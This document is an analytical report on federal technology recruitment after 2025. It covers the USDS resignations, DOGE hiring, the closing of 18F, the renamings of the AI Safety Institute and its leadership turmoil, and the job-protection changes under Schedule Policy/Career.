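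The White House was pleased that they left. Harrison Fields, a deputy press secretary, said that "leftover career bureaucrats who don't align with the President or DOGE" were not welcome. Calling them career bureaucrats was inaccurate, since USDS staff served fixed terms. Katie Miller, a DOGE official, dismissed them as remote workers who hung transgender flags in their workplaces.

The 21 who resigned together were probably about a fifth of the staff who remained after the dismissals. Slodysko and Tau put the share at about a third, based on 65 remaining staff, but Scripps News found 79 dedicated employees still at USDS on 14 March, which suggests there were about 100 before the joint resignation. By the same figures, USDS lost roughly 80 people in eight weeks. DOGE had dismissed 30 to 50 of them, so roughly 30 to 50 left in other ways.

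### Why they resigned

Most of the stated reasons were objections to the new mission and the people in charge of it, which a promise of job security would not have answered. The 21 said they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or to "dismantle critical public services". Anne Marshall, the unit's director of data science and engineering, had spent 13 years at Amazon and more than a year at USDS. In resigning, Marshall wrote that DOGE's actions so far had destroyed any belief that it could continue the work of USDS. Naveen Eluthesen, an engineer who had worked at Amazon and Twitter, called DOGE's methods "reckless, incompetent, and disrespectful".

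A related complaint was that a promise had been broken. WBHM's *21 DOGE staffers resign, saying they won't help 'dismantle' public services* quotes the signers as writing that each had left a senior technology job "to pursue nonpartisan public service" and had stood ready to work with the incoming officials. They had accepted lower pay on the understanding that the work would be nonpartisan. Cole told Scripps News that DOGE had turned nonpartisan experts into "a political vehicle" and that she had not signed up for this. Such a promise is harder to restore than the remote-work arrangement that the Homeland Security data scientist lost, because no contract can guarantee that a White House office will stay out of politics.

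Some people also saw their projects lose most of their staff. Cole's team built software that public health investigators use to trace diseases such as anthrax and Zika. On the day Cole resigned, nearly all of the team lost their jobs and computer access, with no time to hand over their work. Another employee, who had been at USDS since 2020, told Goldman that the rest of his team had been fired and he was finishing a project alone. He had accepted that his time at USDS was over but wanted to complete the project before he resigned.

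Fear of dismissal is the hardest motive to judge. In the passages quoted in news reports, the 21 described the firings as a danger to the public and did not mention their own jobs. But they wrote 11 days after a large part of the office was fired, and people who expect to be fired may prefer to resign first, on principle. Dismissal was a bigger concern for the product managers, whose colleagues had been among the main targets, than for the engineers, because DOGE had dismissed only one engineer and was trying to keep the rest.

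At least some of these technologists left jobs that were reasonably safe by the standards of that month because the mission had changed. How far this applies to other technologists is less certain. People who joined USDS had already chosen mission over money, so one would expect them to react strongly when the mission changed. They also had little to lose by leaving, since nobody in the unit was waiting for a pension and former Amazon engineers could expect to find other work. "We are not building careers in federal government," a serving employee told Goldman. An IT specialist with 15 years at the Treasury might have disliked DOGE just as much but stayed.

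### The closing of 18F

Staff at 18F had no such choice. In early February, Musk wrote on X that the unit had been "deleted" and shared a post that called it a "far left government computer office" and pointed to its work on Direct File. Around the same time, GSA's leaders were planning to halve the agency's spending.

Thomas Shedd, who ran the part of GSA that contained 18F, emailed its staff at about one in the morning on Saturday, 1 March. Shedd wrote that GSA had identified the office as "non-critical" and was closing it on "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and the agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). Shedd also cited a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting", by which the agency meant contracts that produced only reports, research or coaching. That label fitted 18F badly because it built working software, though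 past audits critical of the office gave GSA better grounds for reviewing it than those Shedd cited.

The 18F staff, whom GSA had already locked out of their computers, replied on a new website. In a statement that Willison quotes in *18f.org*, they described themselves as nonpartisan civil servants who had been doing "exactly the type of work that DOGE claims to want". They said that the director of their own division had called them "the gold standard" of civic technology.

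GSA closed 18F through a reduction in force. The rules that rank employees by tenure and performance offer little protection when an agency abolishes an entire office, because few or no jobs remain for higher-ranked employees. Heckman (2025) reports in *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE* that 80 former employees filed a class appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board in May 2025. They argued that Musk and DOGE had unlawfully targeted them and that GSA had not followed the layoff rules.

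In one respect, 18F's closing is more discouraging to technologists considering government work than the USDS resignations. USDS employees who came to dislike the new management could at least decide when to leave. At 18F, a good reputation and willingness to work for the new administration made no difference, and a connection with a politically contested project may have counted against the whole office. Carter Baxter, who had worked at 18F for almost four years, predicted that the government would "never be able to attract" such talent again.

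### The technologists who joined DOGE

DOGE, meanwhile, was finding willing technologists, largely through Musk's circle. *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew*, by Asher-Schapiro, Bing and colleagues, reports that DOGE's staff included employees of Musk's companies and those of his allies, along with young people he had recruited. Steve Davis, who had cut costs for Musk at X and at his tunneling firm, the Boring Company, had authority over hiring for the temporary organization until Gleason took office, according to testimony that GAO cites. One source told Scripps News that Musk hosted interviews for DOGE staff in the office building next to the White House.

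The temporary organization offered little job security, since it had a published closing date, could accept volunteers, and might make appointments that lasted only as long as it did. People still joined, including Sahil Lavingia, who founded the online marketplace Gumroad and was the second person hired at Pinterest. After a friend put him in touch with DOGE, he joined in March 2025 to work unpaid at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Lavingia had applied to USDS about ten years earlier, hoping to use his programming skills in government. In *Ex-DOGE engineer says federal abuse was 'relatively nonexistent'*, Samson quotes his view that few other jobs would let a programmer have "a larger impact".

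Lavingia's motive was much like that of the people who had just resigned. He wanted to write code that would affect many people, and he did not need a salary or a long-term job. He sought out both USDS under Obama and DOGE under Trump, which suggests that some technologists care more about the scale of the work than about who is president. Others presumably joined DOGE because they agreed with the aim of cutting government, and would not have joined the old USDS. The change of mission repelled some technologists and attracted others, which one would not predict from job insecurity alone.

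However, an engineer from one of Musk's companies may have been thinking about their standing with Musk, who could reward them after they left DOGE. Recruitment through friends and employers also doesn't show how well a public advertisement on the same terms would have worked. DOGE also recruited few engineers. *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out*, written by a Homeland Security data scientist, says that the "handful of DOGE engineers" did not begin to replace the technical staff the government was losing.

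GAO found that at least 128 of the 206 DOGE personnel it identified in White House positions between January 2025 and January 2026 had left those positions by the end of that period. Musk and Davis both left in May 2025, and Lavingia spent 55 days at Veterans Affairs. Lavingia said afterwards that abuse in the federal government was "relatively nonexistent", which was at odds with the reason Musk gave for much of DOGE's work.

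That figure is a poor measure of how long DOGE's recruits stayed, because GAO counted everyone employed by the renamed USDS. Of the 206 people, 127 were digital services experts or consultants, the kind of title the old service used. By mid-January 2026, 107 of these had left, accounting for most of the known departures. This loss was far greater than the normal turnover of a unit with two-year tours, which would replace about half its staff in a year.

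Some DOGE staff who left the White House also stayed in government. Michigan Public reported in June 2025 that many DOGE staff had moved into permanent jobs at agencies. These jobs gave some people who had arrived for a short campaign more job security than most USDS recruits had ever had. Government Executive counted more than 100 of Musk's followers still in government after he left. A few joined the National Design Studio, a new White House team under the Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia that redesigns government websites.

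### Recruiting again

By early September 2025 Gleason, who headed the office that had dismissed dozens of its own staff that February, was calling for more technologists in government. "There's not enough tech talent here," Gleason told a health technology conference, according to Fast Company's *DOGE Spent Months Slashing Government Jobs* (2025). "We need more of it."

The shortage Gleason described came first from departures and then from limits on hiring. It was not evidence that technologists were refusing to apply. A governmentwide hiring freeze was still in force and was due to last until 15 October, after which agencies could make only one hire for every four people who left. Most agencies could not have taken on many engineers at that point even if thousands had applied.

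Lavingia said that DOGE's "political alignment interview" also kept people out. He was speaking at a hacking conference in August, probably in the public interview *Getting Out of DOGE* (Klasfeld and Lavingia, 2025), and he urged technologists to consider government work all the same. He argued that most software engineers are Democrats, so an employer that cannot hire Democrats will struggle to find many engineers. The accounts of the January interviews and Fields's statement about who was welcome at USDS make it easy to believe that DOGE screened for politics. But the number of candidates it lost that way is unknown, and Lavingia offered no figures for engineers' party loyalties.

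Screening of this kind reduces recruitment because interviewers may reject engineers who are willing to serve, and other engineers may not apply after hearing about the interviews. The essay questions in federal job applications have raised the same concern about discouraging applicants. Higher pay would not recruit either group, and guaranteed job security would not help recruit the engineers whom interviewers reject. If Lavingia is right, some of the difficulty in hiring came from the employer's preferences and would end if those preferences changed.

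The permanent part of USDS had been recruiting since at least the summer of 2025. By January 2026 it had about 70 staff and was advertising two-year terms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026). Its recruiting post read, "Your tour of civic duty starts here." Gleason encouraged applicants by pointing to online passport renewals and veterans' benefits, the kind of work that had drawn people to USDS before 2025. A former USDS engineer called it "laughable" for the DOGE Service to build its legacy on projects from earlier years.

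If GAO's count is complete, only 20 of the digital services experts and consultants remained that month, so most of the 70 were probably newcomers or people with other job titles. Some technologists were therefore still willing to join USDS after the upheaval there. But 70 is less than half the size of the office Trump inherited. We cannot tell whether USDS was struggling to attract technologists without knowing how many people applied or how many posts Gleason had money to fill.

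In a January 2026 report quoted by MeriTalk, the Partnership for Public Service warned that closing 18F and remaking USDS "may have discouraged top candidates", and that keeping the old units might have cost less than building a new program. Max Stier, the organization's head, said experienced people from industry would want to know what career the government was offering them. These are informed judgments, but the Partnership had no count of candidates who had stayed away.

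The DOGE Service kept recruiting after its temporary organization reached its closing date in July 2026. NOTUS reported in mid-2026 that the service was replacing staff who had been laid off or had quit in protest, and quoted Gleason as saying that recruiting "top-tier talent" was one of the biggest things it did. By then the service was competing for recruits with Tech Force, OPM's larger program for similar work, which had brought in about 500 engineers by November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026).

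## The AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

While USDS lost most of its staff and the General Services Administration closed 18F, a third technical unit survived the change of president and kept hiring. The unit is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) from November 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026.

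Many of the people best able to test the most capable models work for the companies that build them, at salaries the government cannot match. But the unit can offer recruits the chance to examine models before their release, which few other employers can.

### The institute as founded

President Biden directed the Commerce Department to create AISI, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute, which was not a regulator, and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's list of the institute's work includes draft guidelines, a joint pre-release test with Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies.

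AISI drew its first senior staff from government, industry and universities. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had been an economic policy adviser in the White House. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, became head of AI safety. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, joined as a senior adviser.

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in 2024, and the unit was still receiving $10 million a year in November 2026, according to ABC News. That would pay about 63 people at the middle of the salary range the unit advertised in early 2026, and fewer after benefits and computing. NIST can add guest researchers and lend its own staff, but a unit with this budget has few openings in any year.

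Pay was high by federal standards. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025), an advertisement for a temporary post in Washington or San Francisco, offered $120,579 to $195,200. The top of that range was about 18 percent below the 2024 median for research computer scientists at software publishers. Trump's hiring freeze began while applications were open, between 16 and 22 January 2025.

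NIST filled such jobs under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency hire without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. NIST's *Supervisory Management and Program Analyst*, a 2024 advertisement for an AISI post in San Francisco, justified direct hiring by citing "a severe shortage of candidates". CAISI's notices from 2026 use the same words. The phrase is part of the legal justification for direct hiring and predates the firings, so its use in 2026 is not evidence that the firings drove applicants away.

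### Kelly's exit and the threat to NIST staff

Kelly left in early February 2025, within three weeks of the inauguration. She had worked on Biden's policies in the White House, and people with that background often leave when the presidency changes hands. Her departure alone gave machine-learning engineers little reason to think that technical jobs at the institute were at risk.

The administration's plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, which Frazier criticized that month, was a much clearer warning. NIST has thousands of staff, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people AISI stood to lose. But the institute was 15 months old, so everyone it had recruited from outside government was in their first or second year, when federal employees have few rights to appeal a dismissal.

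A researcher who had given up an industry salary to join AISI in 2024 could therefore lose the job for having started too recently. An established NIST laboratory had long-serving staff who would remain after a purge of probationary employees and could train replacements. AISI had hardly any such staff, so a candidate had to consider whether the institute would still be operating a year later.

### From safety to standards

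Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI as CAISI in June 2025. In a statement quoted by Mitchell, he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". AISI's standards were voluntary, so the statement makes more sense as a rejection of the binding rules that governments could later base on them.

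Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic" and describes a shift in emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. The new list of tasks partly supports this. The list in NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* begins with guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and then voluntary agreements with private companies, both of which AISI had also worked on. CAISI was also to keep testing for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

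The larger changes concerned other countries. CAISI was to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden malicious behavior in them, and follow international competition in AI. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. In September 2025 it published its first evaluations of Chinese models, which covered several from DeepSeek.

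The work may have changed little for a specialist who measured whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. NIST kept publishing technical papers under the CAISI name, including one on the statistical validity of evaluations and one on monitoring AI systems after release. The change mattered more to people who had joined to promote safety as a public cause, because the new administration had taken "safety" out of the institute's name. The 2024 advertisement for the San Francisco post had listed promoting AI safety to federal agencies among its duties.

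As with DOGE, the new mission probably also attracted some candidates. An engineer who cared about competition with China had more reason to apply to CAISI than to AISI.

### Recruiting as CAISI

Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI 17 tasks, and CAISI was expanding to carry them out when it appealed for AI experts that December, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed federal jobs and guest researcher arrangements among the ways to take part. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI tools that agencies might buy.

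At least three CAISI teams advertised vacancies in 2026. Frontier Assessment wanted technical staff to test American and foreign models, Partnerships wanted a social scientist to manage relations with AI companies, and Applied Systems wanted people to design evaluations. CAISI was probably hiring both to grow and to replace people who had left, since it had new tasks to staff and ABC News reports that it has had departures.

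The advertised pay hardly changed. NIST (2025) offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an evaluation post in December 2025, the same range as in the advertisement from the previous January. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) raised both ends by 1 percent in February, to $121,785 and $197,200. The government was therefore offering almost no extra pay to compensate for the risks that had become visible during the year.

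*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, describes pay as a basic obstacle. It puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what industry pays "even to median AI talent". The top of CAISI's range was more than $50,000 lower. The gap with industry pay predates the 2025 dismissals and would have limited recruitment even without them.

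Despite the salary, recruits have limited job protection. Under CAISI's notice for the Frontier Assessment team, the center can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. Recruits may first have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless officials have certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Those officials may consider the agency's needs and organizational goals as well as the recruit's performance and conduct.

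Under this notice, a probationer's job ends unless a manager acts to keep it, whereas the older rules required a manager to act to dismiss a probationer. A capable researcher could lose the job because priorities had changed or because nobody completed the certification in time. Someone who started at the center in the spring of 2026 would face this deadline in the spring of 2027. Two directors had already left the center, and it had not appointed another by November.

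Conditions unrelated to job security also narrowed the field. NIST's current careers page lists US citizenship and, in most cases, in-person work in Washington or San Francisco as requirements. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. Frontier Assessment applicants must also qualify through experience, which can include research, as a degree alone is not enough. The notice includes four narrative questions, but they are optional and unscored, so they should deter fewer people than compulsory essays would.

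A shortage of applicants at CAISI could have several causes, some of which would remain even if federal jobs were perfectly secure. The vacancies do show that, a year after the firings, the center had money for at least some new staff and was trying to recruit them.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but replaced him within days. The center needed recruits like Burns from the small group of companies whose models it tests, and his selection showed that Commerce was willing to recruit from them.

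According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to the company and says he lasted four days. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology. When the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk.

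The Commerce Department's version appeared in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Department sources told Mitchell that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The site first reported that Burns would leave CAISI, then removed the statement.

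The accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, but the reasons they give are compatible. Going "in a different direction" explains very little, and the quarrel with Anthropic makes the Post's explanation plausible. It is still strange that the White House would have discovered Burns's background so late, since Anthropic was his most recent employer and Commerce presumably knew that. Most likely, the department chose him without properly consulting the White House.

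The Post's version is more worrying for other researchers at AI companies, because they can judge their own competence but cannot predict which company the administration will be fighting with next month. The government's position was also inconsistent, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time. The Commerce version is a little less alarming because it includes no political objection. Even so, the candidate had already left a previous employer and lost the new job before settling into it.

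Burns was to head an office, and administrations give more weight to politics when choosing office heads than when hiring engineers. A junior evaluator from Anthropic might have had no trouble. But an engineer considering applying could not have confirmed that, and the best-known recent case suggested otherwise.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had taken office only on 30 June, became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. But the department's April announcement had presented Fall as the "next Director" who would bring the scientific leadership CAISI needed. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the center still had no permanent leader.

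Even if Fall's departure was planned, a recruit would have struggled to find out who would set the center's priorities a year later. That uncertainty is serious in a small office, where the director decides which research goes ahead and may have to approve someone's continued employment. A replacement from inside NIST could have steadied the staff, since Raman ran the parent agency, but by then he was doing two jobs.

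### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, says the pause was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI.

The administration had an arguable reason, since officials increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed public evaluation might show attackers which model to use. The order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed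 the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In his letter, he praised the center's experts as a trusted resource for leading AI companies and argued that open findings help other researchers. He supported the NSA's role in testing but objected to keeping CAISI's research from the public.

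The halt was narrower than some reports suggest. NIST lists several publications from after the June order, although ABC News wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. These include assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, one released that June and the other in August, and a joint exercise with Britain's institute. Later items, including advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, carry the CAISSI name.

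On 24 November the center issued another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites public comment on how to measure "uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The center could evidently still publish methods and findings about Chinese models. The restriction applied to its reports on how safely certain systems were performing.

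This distinction matters to researchers personally because they use publications to show their ability to later employers, especially after a fixed-term job. CAISI's 2026 job notice for the Applied Systems team listed writing research publications and publicizing findings among the duties. Someone who took that job in order to publish could find that permission depended on which model they had tested and on what the White House thought of the timing.

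Other candidates would mind secrecy much less. Intelligence agencies recruit scientists whose best work stays secret, and a classified finding that stops a dangerous release may matter more than a paper. But this argument will persuade recruits only if they believe officials will act on unpublished findings.

### A second name and a closer White House

The second renaming was part of a change in terminology across the executive branch. Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), first published under the old terminology, had its new title by 30 September 2026. By 12 October the press was calling the center CAISSI.

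NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same tasks as the CAISI page, worded identically except that "SI" replaces "AI". Candidates might be embarrassed to have the new name on a résumé, or they might like it. The renaming is weak evidence about how the government would treat a new employee because, unlike Lutnick's, it came with no criticism of the people who worked there.

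The change in who supervised the center mattered more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with Commerce. Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of the Burns episode.

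In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. An informal arrangement may also leave a recruit unsure whose instructions to follow when two superiors disagree.

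ABC News reports that others argue being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for prominence is fairly strong. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June, while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit, Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington. The center also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. An engineer who joined USDS to improve one agency's website might reach millions of people, but a tester whose results go to the White House could affect whether the public gets a powerful model at all.

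There is less evidence that White House involvement brings the center money. Its allocation was still $10 million in November, months after the White House began helping to manage it. Congress controls the budget, and the America First Policy Institute noted that the center lacks both adequate funding and a statute authorizing it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent part of NIST. Either change would reassure recruits more than informal access to a presidential adviser, because it would be harder for the next administration to reverse.

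White House patrons also come and go. Axios reported that by June, David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy, Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and Cairncross's head of policy planned to leave. In October, Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. USDS's closeness to the White House had not protected it when the president changed.

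### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute went through similar changes, so it offers a partial test of whether the new name caused any trouble the American center had in recruiting. A Conservative government founded it in November 2023. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus toward security threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

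The obvious difference between the two bodies is money. The Associated Press puts the British institute's annual budget at about $80 million, roughly eight times the American center's $10 million. At the middle of CAISI's advertised pay range, $80 million would cover roughly 500 salaries. Neither body spends everything on staff, but the British institute can afford more people and more computing for them to use, which researchers value because testing large models is expensive.

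The two institutes have kept working together since both changed their names, including on the joint exercise that NIST published in the summer of 2026. Losing the word "safety" evidently did not stop either from doing technical work. If the word mattered greatly to recruits, Britain's institute should have had trouble hiring too, although a generous budget could hide the effect by letting it make better offers.

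The 2025 upheaval cannot have caused the American funding gap, because AISI had the same $10 million under Biden. Low funding limited the number of posts under both presidents. The removal of Burns, the vacant directorship, the restrictions on publishing and the new line to the White House all came in 2026. If qualified people became less willing to join that year, these events are more likely causes than the name or the budget, though the memory of the 2025 firings could also be a cause.

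A comparison with Britain cannot show how much each factor mattered, because AI salaries there are generally lower than in San Francisco, which leaves the government a smaller gap to close, and its civil service had no equivalent of the February 2025 dismissals. An American researcher deciding whether to join CAISSI in late 2026 had to weigh a salary at least $40,000 below the median at a software publisher and a trial year that could end in automatic termination against the chance to test models that very few outsiders ever see.

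## Schedule Policy/Career and other changes to job protection

Under an executive order covering new employees across the government, a recruit at the Commerce Department's AI testing center can lose the job after a year because nobody signed a form. The order is one of several changes the administration made in 2025 and 2026 to how federal jobs can end. The most famous, Schedule Policy/Career, probably affects few working engineers, but some less publicized changes affect almost every technologist who takes an ordinary federal job.

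### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Federal law exempts jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" from the usual procedures for removing staff. Until 2020, presidents applied the exemption only to political appointees, who normally leave with the president who chose them. In October 2020 President Trump issued an executive order creating Schedule F, which extended the exemption to career staff whose work influences policy. President Biden revoked the order in 2021. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) guaranteed an appeal to anyone whom an agency moved onto such a schedule against their will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). Trump reinstated the order on the first day of his second term and renamed Schedule F "Schedule Policy/Career".

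Schedule F had barely started when Biden ended it. By then, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had approved placing 416 of the Office of Management and Budget's 610 employees on the schedule. Six other agencies wanted to list nobody, and one with 234 staff asked for five positions. OPM's final rule of 6 February 2026, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service*, cites these figures as evidence that most agencies will list few people, but they also show that an office close to the president may list most of its staff.

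OPM estimated that 50,000 positions, about 2 percent of the workforce, would move to Schedule Policy/Career. Its proposal drew 40,500 comments in 45 days, with 94 percent opposed and 5 percent in favor. The commenters were self-selected, so these percentages are a poor guide to what software engineers think.

The rule took effect on 9 March 2026 but did not itself reclassify any positions. Agencies propose positions, OPM reviews the justification and the president decides which to move, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. Trump signed the first such order on 3 June. Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* describes it as the culmination of a project from his first term. The order covered about 8,000 positions, less than a sixth of OPM's estimate and roughly one in 290 federal civilian jobs. He can add more by signing another order.

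### What people on the schedule lose and keep

Employees on the schedule are at-will, so the agency can dismiss them without stating a cause. They lose the right to 30 days' notice, to reply, and to an appeal hearing before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The agency also does not have to follow the separate procedure for removing someone for poor performance.

The independent Office of Special Counsel normally examines claims that an agency has retaliated against someone for reporting wrongdoing. For staff on Schedule Policy/Career, each agency will instead write its own policy and investigate these claims itself, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). For example, a security chief who reported that their department had left a database exposed would have to bring any retaliation complaint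 to that department. Discrimination complaints can still go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

Staff on the schedule also lose eligibility for recruitment, relocation and retention payments and for help with student loans, according to Federal News Network's *OPM’s Kupor defends Schedule Policy/Career, as finalization nears* (2026). The final rule lets existing agreements continue until they end, so the restriction mainly affects future recruits. Agencies use these payments to compete for people with scarce skills. Without them, agencies would have fewer ways to make up for the reduced job security of a technical post on the schedule.

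Agencies must still fill a listed job by the procedure they used before, which for most career posts means open competition on merit. They may not require a pledge of support for the president or his policies. New hires serve the usual trial period. According to the Congressional Research Service, they gain competitive status after two years of continuous service in the same or similar positions. This status makes them eligible to transfer to a competitive-service job without competing again, so a technologist could use it to move to a protected post.

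OPM considered letting existing staff keep their protections, but decided against it because they hold about 45,000 of the 50,000 positions it expected to list. It acknowledged that the change upsets the expectations of people who had built up expertise in one agency believing their jobs were secure, but thought the harm was small. Applicants may therefore lose the protections they start with, even if they stay in the same job.

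### Whether technical jobs are on the list

Commenters told OPM that placing scientific and cybersecurity jobs on Schedule Policy/Career would make them harder to fill. OPM replied that they were exaggerating. It wrote that a job's technical content does not determine whether it goes on the schedule, and that "relatively few" line scientists, cybersecurity staff and other technical workers should qualify, because most do not influence policy. Its examples of qualifying duties were deciding which scientific projects receive resources across an agency and deciding whether to ask Congress for money for new ones.

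By that test, someone who writes software for veterans' benefits or measures what an AI model can do should stay off the schedule. The head of a department's AI program, who decides which systems it will buy and drafts its rules for using them, could easily be on it. Many jobs fall between the two. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order and OPM's instructions also cover people who view, circulate or otherwise work with unpublished regulations and policy proposals. An AI specialist who often checks draft regulations for colleagues might meet that description without deciding anything.

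A technologist's job protection also depends partly on duties that the employer can change. OPM wrote that if employees objected that they did no policy work, the administration could simply tell them that "these tasks are now part of your ongoing responsibilities". OPM was explaining why employees need no hearing before the president lists their jobs.

The total of 8,000 positions does not show how many are technical. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the schedule includes the attorneys who draft decisions for others to sign at the Merit Systems Protection Board. Their inclusion suggests that the administration will list expert staff as well as the managers they advise, so technologists in similar advisory jobs have some reason for concern. The Federation of American Scientists advises overseers to watch for lists that cover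 whole offices, or roles that mainly involve technical work or service delivery.

### The lawsuits over the schedule

The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump reinstated the order. A federal court in Washington paused the case while OPM wrote its rule. In March 2026 the court agreed that the union could file a new complaint within 14 days of the president placing jobs on the schedule, and the June order started that period. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, and four unions filed a second suit in Maryland. Neither suit had stopped the schedule from operating by the end of July, when Baker and colleagues described the listing of the board's attorneys.

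Much depends on whether the phrase about policy-making jobs can cover career staff. Opponents argue that Congress meant it as a label for political appointees, and that several other statutes use the same words to define that group. OPM answers that each of those definitions applies only to its own section of the law, and that Congress joined four ordinary descriptions with "or", any of which may fit a career job. OPM had taken the opponents' view in its 2024 rule. The Supreme Court ruled that same year that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which may help the challengers.

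Getting a court to review a position's placement on Schedule Policy/Career may be difficult. Courts can strike down an agency's decision when the agency has not justified it, and an appeals court once overturned an OPM reclassification on that ground. But the president is not an agency under the law that allows such review. The final rule has the president, instead of OPM, place positions on the schedule, which may prevent such review. OPM also cites appeals court rulings that such judgments are "inherently discretionary".

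### What commenters said about recruitment

Many commenters predicted that applicants would avoid jobs they might lose at the next change of administration. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, warned in *EPN Comments on OPM Schedule P C proposal* (2025) that the schedule would "seriously hinder workforce recruitment and retention". Others feared that it would remove one of the few advantages the government has over other employers. In 2024, OPM had also concluded that Schedule F would harm recruitment.

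In the final rule, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) reversed that conclusion. It said its earlier forecast had assumed a return to patronage, with short-term political appointees taking over career jobs, which the new order forbids. OPM argued that applicants will know they were chosen on merit and that employees who do good work have little reason to fear dismissal. It added that most American employers also hire at will.

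OPM's main evidence is a Congressional Budget Office estimate that three-quarters of federal employees value the removal protections at less than 5 percent of salary. OPM concludes that these employees care little about the protections. But 5 percent of the mid-range GS-14 salary that OPM uses in its own calculations is about $8,000 a year, so many of them could still place a substantial value on the protections, and the remaining quarter value them at 5 percent of salary or more. The estimate also does not separate out technologists, who might care less than average because they can find other work quickly.

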